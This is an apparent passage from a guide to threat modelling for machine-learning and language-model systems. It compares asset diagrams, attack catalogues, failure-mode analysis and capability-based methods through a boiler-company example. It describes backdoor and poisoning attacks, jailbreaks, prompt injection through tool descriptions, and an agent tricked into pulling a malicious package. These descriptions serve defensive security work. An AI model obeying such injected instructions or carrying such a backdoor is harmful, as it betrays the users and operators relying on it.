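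The model has four states:

- *Preprocessed*: the design exists, but the parameters are untrained.
- *Trained*: training has adjusted the parameters but is not finished.
- *Refined*: after further training and tests, the model is fit for use.
- *Deployed* (also written "Deployment"): the model is answering real queries.

The name "Preprocessed" is unfortunate, since it suggests a model that has already been through something. "Designed" would be clearer.

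The same asset needs different protection in each state. Later tests may reveal tampering with a Trained model, but a Refined model has already been tested, so any tampering with it goes straight to customers. The team could therefore require a digital signature when the model becomes Refined and a signature check at deployment.

Karagjaur describes a single forward path from design to deployment, which does not match the boiler company's routine. The company started with a model trained by someone else, so the model needs an initial state such as "Downloaded, not yet checked". After each monthly retraining, the model should return to "Trained" and pass the tests again. A "Retired" state would also help, because old versions hold much of the same private information as the current one and are easy to forget.

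### The three process diagrams

Class diagrams don't show the order of events, so Karagjaur also uses Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN), a standard way of drawing procedures. A BPMN diagram is divided into parallel lanes, one for each participant. Boxes in a lane represent that participant's tasks, and arrows show the order of tasks and the handovers between lanes. In the thesis, most lanes represent system assets, and an extra one represents the person who starts the training or inference process.

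In the diagram, an engineer starts the training process, and the enabling software creates an untrained model from the company's design. Meanwhile, the training system prepares the training and test data. It then trains, tests and refines the model. The model is deployed once it passes the tests, so much depends on the test data.

In the inference process, a user submits a query to the interface, which sends it to the enabling software for preprocessing, including filtering. The software returns the prepared query to the interface, which passes it to the ML processing system. That system sends the query and the deployed model to the hardware, which does the calculations and stores operational data between cycles. The answer then returns to the user. Because the query goes back to the interface after filtering, an attacker who controls the interface could replace harmless text with harmful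 text after the filter has approved it. This weakness is not visible in the class diagram. The boiler company could prevent this attack by having the filter pass its output directly to the model.

The fine-tuning process covers one variant, in which users' input becomes new training material. Input data enters through the interface, the enabling software prepares it, and the training system uses it to retrain the model and returns the result for deployment. The class diagram has no association between the interface and the training system, so it does not show that a customer's message can change the model's parameters. If the company retrains on recent chats, anyone who can open the chat window has some influence over parameters that the company rated at level 3 for integrity. Karagjaur's description does not mention a test between retraining and redeployment, although the training process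 has one, so the company should add one here too.

The process diagrams also have faults. The inference diagram gives the ML processing system and two of its components separate lanes, so one of the handovers is from the system to its own component. Karagjaur treats the engineer and the end user as auxiliary and gives them no matching assets, even though an engineer's account is an obvious target. A fourth BPMN diagram lists the security requirements for each system asset, but the requirements are independent of one another and have no order to show, so a table would work equally well.

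A team short of time can begin with the class diagram and the inference process, then draw the fine-tuning process if it retrains the model on what users type.

### A later version from Tartu

The diagram appears to have a successor in the "AI System Asset Meta-model", which Ekeh presented in June 2026 in *Towards Model-driven Trustworthiness Assessment of AI Systems*. This UML class diagram also follows ISSRM and has nearly the same system and business assets. Ekeh is a doctoral student of Matulevičius, who supervised Karagjaur. The paper does not cite Karagjaur's thesis and credits the model to a 2025 technical report by Ekeh and Matulevičius. However, *Towards Secure AI-Driven Security Assessment* (Ekeh, Antipenko and Matulevicius, 2026) lists Karagjaur as the third author of that report, so the model very probably descends from the thesis.

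The main change is in how analysts use the diagram. They fill it in for a particular system from public documentation, then count how many functional and security requirements the system meets. Several of the functional requirements that Ekeh and colleagues quote, such as "Train the model" and "Deploy the ML model", closely match the methods in Karagjaur's boxes. This gives the methods a practical use, because analysts can look for each function in the real system.

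Ekeh applied the model to eight systems, including Mistral AI, Pythia and Qwen3. Three met more than 60% of the functional requirements, while the lowest, OpenELM, met 38.2%. All eight met less than 40% of the security requirements. With suitable security controls added in the analysis, all eight rose above 60%.

This is better evidence than Karagjaur's single test on Mistral Small that the diagram fits different systems. It is much weaker evidence of how secure the eight systems are. Several are models that anyone can download, and their security depends largely on choices made by whoever installs them, which the publisher's documentation cannot describe. The improvement is also unsurprising, because the score counts satisfied requirements, so adding controls that satisfy them must raise it.

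### How data flow diagrams differ

Neither the thesis nor Ekeh's paper marks trust boundaries on the class diagram. Data flow diagrams show these boundaries and the direction in which data moves. *Threat Modelling for AI/ML-Based Healthcare Systems*, Jaal's 2024 master's thesis at Tallinn University of Technology, includes one for a hospital that develops its own machine learning model. Jaal and Bahsi presented the model again in 2025 in *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems*. Bahsi had supervised Jaal's thesis, so the paper is not an independent check.

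In the hospital example, sensors measure a patient's blood sugar, heart rate and blood oxygen. The readings go through a controller and a smartphone app to the central healthcare system, which doctors also use. The central system supplies raw data for training and sends prediction requests to the model. The diagram has two external entities (patients and doctors), ten processes, two data stores and 25 data flows. The machine learning part has four of the processes (data engineering, model training, model tuning and performance monitoring) and one of the data stores, a registry that holds the models and their version details.

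Jaal divides the system into six trust boundaries, for the sensors, the patient, the doctor, data processing, model development and model operation. Jaal and Bahsi look for threats to every flow that crosses a boundary and to the elements at both ends, and they treat everything else as trusted. Labelled data crosses a boundary between data engineering and training, because different teams may handle it and an attacker would gain a lot by changing the labels. The trained model stays within one boundary when it passes from training to tuning, so they do not examine that flow.

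Ten of the 18 threats found to the machine learning part were to data flows, partly because the part has nine flows and only five other elements. Still, a class diagram cannot directly show a flow, so an analyst who used only a class diagram would have no obvious place to record most of these threats.

The diagrams answer different questions:

| Question | Class diagram | BPMN process diagram | Data flow diagram |
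|---|---|---|---|
| Which components contain others, and how many are there? | Yes | No | Only roughly |
| Which business asset depends on which component? | Yes | Partly | Partly, from the names of flows and stores |
| Which way does data move? | No | Yes | Yes |
| In what order do things happen? | No | Yes | No |
| Where does trust change? | No | Only if each lane has a different operator | Yes |

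According to Jaal, data flow diagrams use simple notation, help manage complexity and do not depend on any particular technology. They are probably the better choice for a first meeting with people who have never seen UML. The class diagram is more useful afterwards, when the team needs a stable list of assets to refer to in its tables.

A team that wants only one drawing can add boundaries to the class diagram. Each system asset gets an "operator" attribute, which names the organisation or team in charge of it. Wherever an association joins two assets with different operators, the team draws a dashed line across it and adds an arrow to show which way the data flows. At the boiler company, boundaries would appear between the customer and the chat window, between the company's software and the rented server, and between the model's publisher and the retraining job.

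### Common faults

Most faults in these diagrams come from showing too much or too little detail, or from leaving out trust boundaries or what other companies supply.

Two of the studies that Jaal and Bahsi reviewed are the clearest cases of too little detail. Cagnazzo and colleagues drew the whole machine learning model as a single external entity. In STRIDE, the type of element determines which threats the analyst considers. For an external entity these are only spoofing and repudiation, so an analyst using that diagram would have no prompt to ask whether someone could alter or steal the model. Wilhjelm and Younis drew the model as one process and did not separate the application from the store of model files.

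Jaal and Bahsi represented their model registry as a data store because, they argued, it answers requests much as a database does. Four experts they surveyed agreed, though these came from the researchers' own professional contacts. But in their diagram, the central healthcare system sends queries to the registry and receives predictions back, and a store of files cannot make predictions. A program has to load and run the model, and the diagram has no process for that program. STRIDE does not apply spoofing or elevation of privilege to data stores, so an analyst would not check whether an attacker could take over the program and gain its access rights. Karagjaur avoids this mistake by drawing separate boxes for the model, the software and the hardware.

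Too little detail also becomes visible later, when one system asset appears in most rows of the threat table. Ten of Karagjaur's 13 threats to input data name the input interface, which covers a web page, identity checks and filtering. A team that finds such a pattern should divide the box, at least where different people maintain the pieces. If several boxes have the same operator, threats and controls, the diagram has too much detail, and the team can merge them without losing anything. But simplifying can hide threats. Jaal and Bahsi drew data engineering as one process, although they acknowledged that the people who label the data create additional ways in for an attacker.

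When a diagram has no trust boundaries, the team cannot explain why one link needs encryption or identity checks and another does not, so the requirements tend to be the same for every link. A misplaced boundary is harder to notice because it hides threats without leaving any sign. One of the surveyed experts pointed out that the hospital model barely covered insiders, a predictable result of trusting everything inside a boundary. A hospital engineer who works on both training and tuning could alter the model between the two steps, and a team following the method would never examine that flow. Before excluding anything, the team should ask what the least trustworthy person inside the boundary could do.

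Vendors' components are easy to overlook because the people drawing the diagram don't maintain them. Jaal and Bahsi distinguish three ways of obtaining machine learning: calling another company's service, installing a ready-made model, and developing one in-house. Their diagram covers only in-house development, and they say that the other two bring different threats, such as cloud administrators whom the customer cannot fully trust. Many systems use one of those other two approaches. Ekeh and colleagues reviewed nine papers from 2025 on assistants built on large language models and found that the most common design processed data locally but ran the model in the cloud. Nine papers is a small sample, but a diagram that assumed in-house development would misrepresent any assistant built this way.

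The fault is visible when nobody can name a box's operator, or when the diagram shows a model but no system that trained it. The boiler company's first draft would probably include its own retraining job but omit the system the publisher used to train the original model. That system belongs in the diagram even if the company knows nothing about its contents, so that the team at least remembers to ask for evidence. Hosted services also need named boxes. Karagjaur combined the hardware, software and infrastructure into one box when redrawing the diagram for Mistral Small on its maker's own platform, which is reasonable as long as the box carries the vendor's name.

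Tools that the model can use belong in the diagram too. *Threat Modeling for AI* describes AI agents that write and run their own scripts and act on external systems. None of Karagjaur's seven system assets covers such tools. If the boiler assistant could book engineers' visits, the booking system would need its own box, an association with the model, and an operator. The customer's appointment would be another business asset on that association.

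## Finding the threats to each asset

The boiler company's asset diagram shows where its support tickets go, but not what could go wrong there. An analyst can look up known attacks in a catalogue, or ask the people in charge of the tickets what could go wrong with them. The analyst can also work out what an attacker could read or change, and compare that with what known attacks require. The three methods use the same asset list but find different threats.

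### Working from a catalogue

A catalogue is the quickest place to start and requires the least knowledge of machine learning.

1. Choose one or more catalogues and write down the edition and date of each.
2. Take one business asset and collect every attack that could harm it. Do the same for the system assets that handle it, because some catalogues name only the component.
3. Rewrite each attack as a record about the company's own system.
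4. Search for attacks that researchers have published since the catalogue's date.
5. Repeat for the next business asset.

A tool called ThreatFinderAI automates part of the lookup.

Karagjaur compiled a catalogue of this kind from published research. Searches of four research libraries between February and April 2024 returned 220 results. Karagjaur removed duplicates, judged the rest by title and abstract, and kept 40. Karagjaur then added four papers found by following references and restored one that the exclusion rules had removed, for a total of 45. Seven were broad surveys or threat models, so the individual attacks came from the other 38. A general web search added a list of risks from OWASP, a community that publishes free guidance on software security.

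Karagjaur's selection of papers may have left some threats out of the catalogue. Excluding most papers shorter than ten pages probably removed some workshop papers, where new attacks often appear first. The search covered all parts of each paper in IEEE Xplore but only titles in the other three libraries. IEEE Xplore supplied 26 of the 45 papers, so the other libraries may well hold relevant work that the search missed.

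The review produced 13 classes of attack:

| Class | What the attacker does | Narrower variants |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Alters or adds training data so that the model learns the wrong thing | Backdoor, which a secret trigger activates; poisoning that makes the model useless |
| Adversarial attack | Crafts input that the model handles wrongly | Evasion of a classifier; alteration of input on its way to the model; jailbreak |
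| Model inversion | Reconstructs training examples from the model's outputs | – |
| Model extraction | Trains a copy of the model on its answers | Extraction through a side channel |
| Membership inference | Finds out whether a particular record was in the training data | Comparison with imitation ("shadow") models; comparison of a score with a threshold |
| Cyber-physical attack | Exploits the software or hardware on which the model depends | Side channel, such as power consumption; deliberate hardware faults; malicious circuits |
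| Property inference | Learns general facts about the training data | – |
| Fingerprinting | Identifies which model a service uses | – |
| Denial of service | Overloads the system with requests | – |
| Denial of wallet | Runs up the bill for a service that charges by use | – |
| Embedding inversion | Recovers text from its embeddings | – |
| Supply chain attack | Corrupts software, data or a model that the company obtains from others | – |
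| Model manipulation | Changes the model's parameters or structure directly | – |

Karagjaur's figure of 24 variants is the sum of the 13 classes and the 11 narrower forms. It is a poor measure of coverage because some entries are much broader than others. Two techniques for membership inference have separate entries, but a single supply chain entry covers corrupted models, unmaintained libraries and flaws in the deployment platform. The boiler company should split that entry, since whoever checks a downloaded model probably doesn't update the libraries.

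Only jailbreaking and embedding inversion come from research specific to large language models. The other 22 entries come from work on machine learning in general, including image classifiers and malware detectors. Karagjaur argues that language models inherit the weaknesses of other neural networks. This is convincing for poisoning, since language models also learn from data that outsiders can influence, but less so for attacks that depend on tiny changes to an image. The team should treat those image-based entries as candidate threats until it has checked them against its own system.

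### A complete threat record

Karagjaur describes each attack in seven fields, then adds requirements and controls. This is the record for embedding inversion, with the boiler company's details in the last column:

| Field | Karagjaur's record | At the boiler company |
|---|---|---|
| System asset | Supporting IT infrastructure | The database of stored embeddings |
| Business asset | Input data embeddings | Embeddings of customers' earlier questions |
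| Security criterion | Confidentiality | Confidentiality |
| Vulnerability | Embeddings retain enough information to reconstruct much of the text; someone may leak them or gain unauthorised access | The nightly backup is unencrypted |
| Threat agent | An attacker with full knowledge of the system, or none | A contractor who maintains the backups |
| Attack method | Invert the embeddings by a gradient-based or learning-based technique | Train a model to turn the embeddings back into questions |
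| Impact | Earlier input loses its confidentiality, with possible legal consequences | Names, addresses and periods when a house is empty become known |

The two techniques suit attackers with different access to the embedding model. Someone with a copy of the model can guess the text and keep adjusting the guess until its embedding is close to the stolen one. Someone who can only submit text to the model can instead collect many sentences with their embeddings, then train a second model to recover text from embeddings.

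The vulnerability field combines two weaknesses that need different treatment. The boiler company can't stop embeddings from containing information, because that information makes them useful, but it can restrict who reads them.

In Karagjaur's records, the threat agent field contains only how much the attacker knows. A *white-box* attacker knows the whole system and has access to it, a *black-box* attacker has no confidential knowledge, and a *grey-box* attacker is somewhere in between. This helps an analyst judge how hard an attack would be, but not who might attempt it or why. Naming the backup contractor is more useful because the company can then ask whether the contractor needs access to that database.

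In the table of extracted data, Karagjaur marks inferences with an asterisk. The system asset and the criterion both have an asterisk in the printed rows for poisoning, adversarial attacks and model inversion. The attacks therefore come from the papers, but their links to assets depend heavily on one person's judgement, so anyone who reuses the records should check them first.

There are also copying errors. The denial-of-wallet record in the appendix gives the attack method, impact and controls for embedding inversion, so a team that copied it would restrict access to its embeddings instead of guarding against an inflated cloud bill. In the main text, the examples for side channels and malicious circuits are swapped.

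### Public catalogues and how they age

Three public catalogues are good starting points:

| Catalogue | Publisher | Contents | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation | Attack techniques, arranged by stage from reconnaissance to impact | Tracing how an attacker would reach an asset |
| AI 100-2 | US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | A classification of attacks on machine learning, with definitions | Naming threats consistently |
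| Top 10 for LLM Applications | OWASP | Leading risks for applications that use large language models | A first check of a language model system |

Mauri and Damiani mention a larger list from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, which identifies 78 risks in a generic machine learning system and ranks the top ten. Karagjaur points out that OWASP's list does not connect its risks to a system's assets, and ATLAS follows the attacker's steps, so a team using either one has to add the asset fields itself.

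The publishers revise these catalogues. Karagjaur's thesis uses OWASP's 2025 edition, so a team that copies OWASP's advice from the thesis will still be using that edition after OWASP replaces it. It is better to download each catalogue from its publisher when the work starts and record the version number or date at the top of the threat list, so that later readers can tell which attacks the team could not have known about.

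An older threat catalogue can miss attacks made through tool descriptions. Some assistants can call other programs, or tools, and the system adds a description of each tool to the prompt so that the model can use it. *Threat Modeling for AI*, by researchers at Intel, explains that an attacker who can edit such a description can insert instructions into the prompt. The attack works without the attacker seeing the user's question or the user typing anything harmful.

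None of Karagjaur's 24 entries describes this route. The closest is jailbreaking, which the thesis also calls prompt injection, but in that entry the malicious text arrives through the user interface. An analyst who relied on it might filter customers' messages and leave tool descriptions unchecked. The gap is only partly due to the thesis's age. Karagjaur's search terms included "jailbreak" and "inference attack" but not "prompt injection", "agent" or "tool", so a new search with the same terms could easily miss the attack again.

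A catalogue suits a team that is new to machine learning or has little time. It takes little effort because others have done the research, although someone must still remove irrelevant entries. Like other methods that start from attackers, it tends to miss accidents and unpublished attacks.

### Working from failure modes

STRIDE-AI starts from the ways an asset could fail, whether or not the attack has a name. It adapts Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, which engineers use to find weaknesses in products and manufacturing processes.

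1. List what the asset must do and must not do.
2. Note what each of these functions needs from other assets.
3. Ask how the asset could fail at each function, and record the causes and effects.
4. Decide which of STRIDE-AI's six security properties each failure would damage, and note the matching STRIDE threat.
5. Work out the conditions under which the threat could happen in the actual system.

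The second step often reveals dependencies. The assistant can learn correct repairs from the boiler company's tickets only if they record what fixed each boiler. That depends on engineers reporting back after a visit, so a change in how they fill in their forms could damage the model months later.

Mauri and Damiani describe failure modes for seven kinds of data. The table covers all of them except validation data, with examples from the boiler company.

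| Data asset | How it can fail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | People write them without considering how the model will be used, what the law requires or how serious a leak would be | The accuracy target assumes that engineers may use customers' full messages |
| Raw data | It doesn't represent the cases the model will meet | Most tickets concern boilers that the company no longer sells |
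| Labelled data | Enough items disappear, enough false items enter, or enough labels change | Someone submits a batch of fake tickets |
| Augmented data (extra examples made from existing ones) | It is inconsistent with the original data | A rewording program changes "close the valve" to "open the valve" |
| Held-out test cases | Results on them don't reflect the goals of the business | None of the test questions mentions a gas leak |
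| Inferences | They convey little useful information | The assistant tells everyone to call an engineer |

Most of these failures can happen without an attacker, and some do not fit STRIDE. If the tickets represent the wrong boilers, nobody has tampered with anything or pretended to be someone else. The team should still keep such a failure on its list.

The failure mode for inferences is too narrow for a language model. Mauri and Damiani describe it as high entropy, which roughly means that the model spreads its confidence over many possible answers. But an assistant may invent a dangerous relighting procedure with high confidence, and therefore low entropy. The boiler company needs to add "confident but wrong" as a separate failure mode.

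### Following one asset through a case study

Mauri and Damiani tried STRIDE-AI on Lightsource, the solar energy company in the earlier example of signed sensor readings. At each power station, a data logger collects the readings and sends them to the company's own system. Software there removes identifying details, then passes the data to TOREADOR, an analytics platform from an EU-funded research project. TOREADOR trains the model and returns its predictions, which staff use to plan repairs.

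The stream of training data is one asset in this system. It counts as labelled data, so it fails if items disappear, false items enter or labels change. The analyst therefore assigns it the security properties of integrity and authenticity, which correspond to the STRIDE threats of tampering and spoofing.

The analyst draws a threat tree to find out how each threat could happen. The threat is at the top, and the branches below show the conditions that would make it possible. The tampering tree has one branch for inserting false readings and another for changing the labels on real ones. Mauri and Damiani remove the branch for false readings because the loggers sign their readings, but keep the one for labels, which the signatures don't cover.

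In the spoofing tree, an attacker poses either as Lightsource to the platform or as the platform to Lightsource. TOREADOR supports two-factor authentication, but if Lightsource's accounts need only a name and password, an attacker could get both by phishing. A successful impostor could then change the training data, so spoofing may be the first step of a tampering attack. The team should record that connection, because stronger logins would reduce both risks.

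The tree leaves out one of the method's own failure modes, missing data. Someone with access to the stream could delete the readings from panels that are about to fail. Every remaining signature would still be valid, but the model would never learn what a failing panel looks like. Mauri and Damiani simplified the tree for publication, so a fuller version may have included this. Even so, analysts should check each finished tree against the list of failure modes.

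The case study also covers a threat that a catalogue search might miss. An attacker with access to the platform could move the model from a GPU to a CPU, which would double its response time and make its predictions out of date. Karagjaur's denial-of-service record includes slower processing, but only as a result of computationally demanding or excessive requests.

Working from failure modes takes more time than using a catalogue, because the people responsible for each asset have to describe what it does and a security analyst has to turn their answers into threats. For Lightsource, mapping eight data assets produced 24 asset-threat combinations, any of which might need its own tree. None of the 24 concerns confidentiality, although the company removes identifying details from its data, presumably because it considers them sensitive.

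This method suits unusual systems that catalogues cover poorly, and systems where accidents could do as much harm as attacks. It requires access to people who know the assets well, so it works badly for a model that another company runs.

### Working from an attacker's capabilities

*Threat Modeling for AI* starts from what an attacker could do to each asset. The Intel researchers divide confidentiality and integrity into four capabilities each and leave availability whole, which makes nine:

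| Capability | Meaning | Example at the boiler company |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Read the whole asset | An administrator copies the parameters |
| Partially inspect | Read part of it | A contractor sees this month's tickets |
| Indirectly inspect | Infer its properties from its effects | A competitor deduces the model's design from its response times |
| Monitor | See whether and how often the system uses it | A network provider counts customers' questions |
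| Make arbitrary changes | Change any part of it | An engineer replaces the parameter file |
| Make limited changes | Change only a part, or only in certain ways | A temporary worker edits a few tickets without attracting attention |
| Influence | Affect it through a related asset | Someone who edits tickets changes the next version of the model |
| Contribute | Add to it without being able to read it | A customer submits a ticket |
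| Withhold | Prevent others from using it | Ransomware locks the ticket archive |

"Contribute" needs special attention in machine learning because the contents of a submitted form may enter a prompt or a training set, where they can change what the model does. In most software, letting the public submit a form without seeing anyone else's is a cautious design.

The analyst records these capabilities for eight types of asset: inputs, outputs, details about outputs (such as confidence scores), datasets, model parameters, hyperparameters, the criteria for testing or monitoring a model, and the results of those tests. Test results are easy to overlook, but a report listing the questions the boiler assistant answers wrongly would help an attacker decide where to start, as well as helping engineers improve the assistant.

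Capabilities usually become weaker as they spread from one asset to another. An attacker who can change tool descriptions freely can only *contribute* to the prompt, because the descriptions are only part of it. Likewise, someone who can change a training set at will can only *influence* the model that learns from it. These rules allow a database specialist to record "a temporary worker can edit tickets" and leave someone else to work out the consequences for the model.

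#### Capabilities that come with other companies' components

The team can examine its own software for vulnerabilities, but it can't inspect the computers on which another company trained a model. The Intel method therefore separates capabilities that arise *within the product* from those the team *inherits* with outside datasets, models and other components. For inherited capabilities, the team records what an attacker might have done before the component arrived and explains why it thinks so.

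The boiler company could safely assume that an attacker had full control over the published model before the download, but this would not be very useful because nearly every attack would then seem possible. The Intel researchers allow the team to assume the attacker had less control if it can give reasons, such as a reliable record of how the publisher made the model, the publisher's reputation, or wide use and study of the model by others.

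Some of these reasons are stronger than others. A signed record of where a model came from is evidence about that file. A good reputation suggests that the publisher is careful, but its employees can still make mistakes or act maliciously. Wide use helps expose common faults but may not expose a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase. The company should record the reason for each assumption and an event that would make it reconsider. For example, it might assume that outsiders could contribute to the publisher's training data but could not change the finished parameters, and review this if the publisher reports a break-in.

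#### Matching capabilities to attacks

The method has two phases. In the first, the analyst goes through every stage of the system's life cycle, from data collection to deployment, and lists the capabilities available over each asset at that stage. The analyst adds inherited capabilities to the same list, which the Intel researchers call the adversary footprint, or *AF*.

In the second phase, the analyst builds a knowledge base of attacks and breaks each one down into the minimum capabilities it needs. The comparison then follows a simple rule. If *R(t)* is the set of requirements for threat *t*:

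*t* is in scope if, for every *r* in *R(t)*, there is some *c* in *AF* that satisfies *r*.

A capability satisfies a requirement if it concerns the same asset and either matches or implies the required capability. For example, "make arbitrary changes" implies "contribute". If any requirement is unmet, the attack is out of scope, and the analyst records why. The Intel researchers have built a program that automates the comparison.

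Their clearest example is a backdoor in a filter for offensive advertisements. The attacker adds a faint pattern to harmless advertisements in the training data, so that the filter learns to associate the pattern with acceptable content. The attacker later places the same pattern on an offensive advertisement, and the filter approves it. There are several ways to corrupt the training data:

| Where the attacker acts | Capability over the training data |
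|---|---|
| In a public dataset that the victim later uses | Make limited changes, because obvious ones would attract attention |
| In the victim's data collection system or storage | Make limited changes, for the same reason |
| In the software that modifies data just before training | Make arbitrary changes, because people rarely save or check this temporary data |
| In the examples that outsiders submit for training | Contribute |

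The attacker needs at least the "contribute" capability, since the attack doesn't require access to anyone else's data. The attacker must also be able to make limited changes to the finished model's input to present the pattern.

At the boiler company, customers can contribute to the training data through the tickets they submit, and they can type anything into the chat window. This meets both requirements for the backdoor, so it is in scope even though no customer has broken into anything. The attack might still fail, since a few strange tickets among thousands might have no effect, but the team now has a reason to investigate.

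The published rule checks each requirement separately, without checking that the same attacker has all the necessary capabilities. If only a temporary worker could alter the training data and only customers could use the assistant, the rule would still treat the backdoor as possible, even though the worker and a customer would have to cooperate. The Intel researchers do recommend analysing different kinds of attacker. The simplest solution is to keep a separate footprint for each kind, plus one for each group that could plausibly work together.

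The result also depends on accurate requirements, and one of the paper's examples shows how easily these go wrong. In it, an AI agent writes Rust programs and can edit the file that lists the packages a program needs. An attacker's prompt leads the agent to add the name of a private package without specifying its source. The build software then downloads a malicious package with the same name from a public registry.

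The Intel researchers list write access to the package file as a requirement, but the agent has this access, and the attacker only influences the file through the prompt. The requirement should be influence over the file, because a team that copied the original requirement and compared it with an outsider's capabilities would rule out the attack in the example.

The other case study, of a system that searches company documents to answer questions, mostly uses the older categories of read, write and execute, so it offers little evidence that the nine finer capabilities are worth the extra work. The paper also doesn't measure how long the analysis takes or how many threats it finds.

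The first analysis is likely to take a lot of work, because someone has to examine every stage and break down every attack. Later ones should take less. When researchers publish a new attack, the team adds its requirements to the knowledge base and compares them with the existing footprint. When the system changes, the team updates the footprint and keeps the knowledge base. The capability method therefore best suits a company that maintains several AI products or depends heavily on outside components. Like a catalogue, it can't identify an attack that nobody has added to the knowledge base.

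### Choosing a method

The support tickets show how much the results differ:

| Method | Threats it would suggest to the support tickets |
|---|---|
| Catalogue | Poisoning, backdoors, and attempts to recover tickets or learn whether a person's ticket was in the training data |
| Failure modes | Missing repair reports, too many tickets about old boilers, and altered labels |
| Capabilities | Customers who can contribute to training, temporary workers who can edit tickets, and a hosting company that can read them |

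The evidence for all three methods comes mainly from examples by the people who developed them, so it is too early to say which finds the most threats. A team can instead choose based on what it lacks. Security staff who are new to machine learning should start with a catalogue, while engineers who know the system well but have no security training may find it easier to discuss failures. If many outside companies have access to the system, the team should record capabilities early, because it will otherwise be hard to keep track of who can do what.

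A small team can combine the methods without completing all of them. The boiler company could search current catalogues for every asset, then hold failure interviews only for assets rated level 3, such as the integrity of the tickets. For each part of the system that accepts outside material, it could ask who can add material and where that material goes next. Asking this takes little time and would have led the team to tool descriptions even if its catalogue had omitted them.

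The same threat will sometimes appear under different names. "Poisoning" from a catalogue, "false items enter the data" from an interview and "customers can contribute to training" from a capability list may all describe one attack. The team should merge these entries if they involve the same threat agent, system asset and harm, and keep the details from each. It should leave them separate if they involve different attackers or weaknesses, because the company may need another control.

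## Building the table from threats to requirements and controls

The boiler company's merged list shows how attackers and accidents could harm its assets, but not what the company should do about those threats. The next step is to enter each threat in a threat-to-requirement table, along with the component where the attack happens, the harm it does and the condition that would reduce the risk. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (Xiong, Buffett and colleagues, 2021) describes threat modelling as a technique for analysing security requirements systematically. By that description, the table is the main product of threat modelling.

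### Columns and codes

Karagjaur provides one table for each of the seven business assets. The columns list the threat, the system asset the attacker exploits, the security criteria the business asset loses, and the security requirement. The six rows below come from four of the tables, with slightly shortened wording and an added column for the business asset.

| Threat | Business asset | System asset | Criteria harmed | Security requirement |
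|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD.T.2 Membership inference attack: shadow training method | Training data | ML system input/API | Confidentiality | MLSI.SR.9 Resist membership inference attack |
| TD.T.5 Poisoning attack | Training data | Machine learning training system; machine learning model | Integrity, availability | MLTS.SR.1 Resist poisoning attack |
| IT.T.5 Model extraction attack | Input data | ML system input/API | Confidentiality | MLSI.SR.8 Resist model extraction attack |
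| IT.T.13 Membership inference attack | Input data | ML system input/API; machine learning model | Confidentiality | MLSI.SR.9 and MLM.SR.2 Resist membership inference |
| MP.T.2 Model extraction attack: side-channel attack | Model parameters | Model extraction attack: side-channel attack | Confidentiality | PH.SR.3 Resist side-channel extraction |
| MLMDP.T.1 Supply chain attack | Development process | Enabling software components | Integrity, availability | ESC.SR.1 Resist supply chain attack |

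In TD.T.5, "TD" stands for training data, "T" for threat, and 5 is the threat's number. In MLTS.SR.1, "MLTS" stands for the machine learning training system and "SR" for security requirement. The thesis's explanation that codes begin with the letters of the business asset is true only of threats. Requirement codes begin with the letters of the system asset, which makes sense because the system is where the company has to make changes.

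| Threat prefix | Business asset | Threats | Requirement prefix | System asset | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD | Training data | 7 | MLSI | ML system input/API | 11 |
| IT | Input data | 13 | PH | Processing hardware | 5 |
| MP | Model parameters | 3 | MLTS | Training system | 3 |
| MOD | Model's operational data | 2 | MLM | Machine learning model | 3 |
| IP | Intellectual property | 1 | ESC | Enabling software components | 1 |
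| IDE | Input data embeddings | 1 | SITI | Supporting IT infrastructure | 1 |
| MLMDP | Development process | 1 | – | ML processing system | 0 |
| | **Total** | **28** | | **Total** | **24** |

The tables have 28 rows for 24 threat variants because four attacks appear under two business assets each. Poisoning, model inversion and membership inference appear under both training data and input data, and the side-channel attack appears under input data and parameters.

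The number of rows for each asset is a poor guide to danger. Input data has 13 rows and the development process has only one, which covers every corrupted library, dataset and downloaded model. A team could split that row into five without finding any new threat.

The codes also create extra work when a team reassigns a threat to a different business asset, because each code includes the asset and has to be changed everywhere it appears. Using plain numbers such as T-017 and listing the business asset in its own column avoids this. The company should never reuse a deleted threat's number, since old reports and tickets may still refer to that threat.

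### One requirement for several threats

Most of the 24 requirements address a single threat, but three address more than one. MLSI.SR.9, "Resist membership inference attack", appears in four rows: the general attack on training data, its two narrower forms, and the attack on input data. The narrower forms differ only in technique, so a requirement that limits what an outsider can find out covers both, and probably any later technique with the same aim.

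A threat may also need more than one requirement. For IT.T.13, the attacker may exploit either the input interface or the model, and Karagjaur gives a requirement for each. TD.T.4 is the same attack on training data through the same two components, but its row has only the interface's requirement. Similarly, TD.T.5 names the training system and the model but has a requirement only for the training system. When a row names two system assets, the team should check that each has a requirement or write down why one is enough.

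### Writing requirements that someone can test

All 24 requirements begin with the word "Resist", followed by the name of the attack, so a reader could fill in the requirement column from the threat column without knowing anything about the system. The fuller wording in the thesis's appendix, that the system "must be resistant to poisoning attacks", has the same problem. Almost any system resists some poisoning but none resists all of it, so nobody can show whether the company has met the requirement.

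Xiong and colleagues describe a design process that ends with a systematic evaluation of the system's security, and an evaluator needs testable requirements to measure the system against. A testable requirement names the component, the condition it must meet and any limit, and includes a procedure that could show a failure. Where possible, it should leave the choice of control open so that the company can replace a control without rewriting the requirement.

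#### Poisoning

For the boiler company, MLTS.SR.1 becomes two requirements:

- **MLTS.SR.1a:** The retraining job shall use a ticket only if an employee other than its author has approved it and nobody has changed it since. *Test:* submit one ticket without approval and another that someone edited after approval. The job must reject both and report them.
- **MLTS.SR.1b:** The company shall not deploy a retrained model that gives a dangerous answer to any of 200 safety questions. *Test:* an engineer puts the questions to each new version and judges the answers. People who write or approve tickets must not see the questions.

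The company needs both ticket approval and safety questions. An approver may overlook a bad ticket, particularly if several tickets are harmful only in combination, and the safety questions may then reveal the damage. But the questions are unlikely to reveal a backdoor that responds to a secret phrase, so the company also has to control what enters the training set.

The wording also makes the workload clear. If 5,000 tickets arrive each month, someone has to approve all of them. The company might decide to require approval only for tickets that contain repair advice, and the requirement should then specify this. The wording "Resist poisoning attack" would not have shown that the company had this decision to make.

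MLTS.SR.1a also reduces the number of requirements. The thesis has separate requirements for poisoning, backdoors, poisoning that makes the model useless, and poisoning through the input interface. The rule about approved tickets applies to all four threats, as long as it also covers any chats the company retrains on.

#### Membership inference

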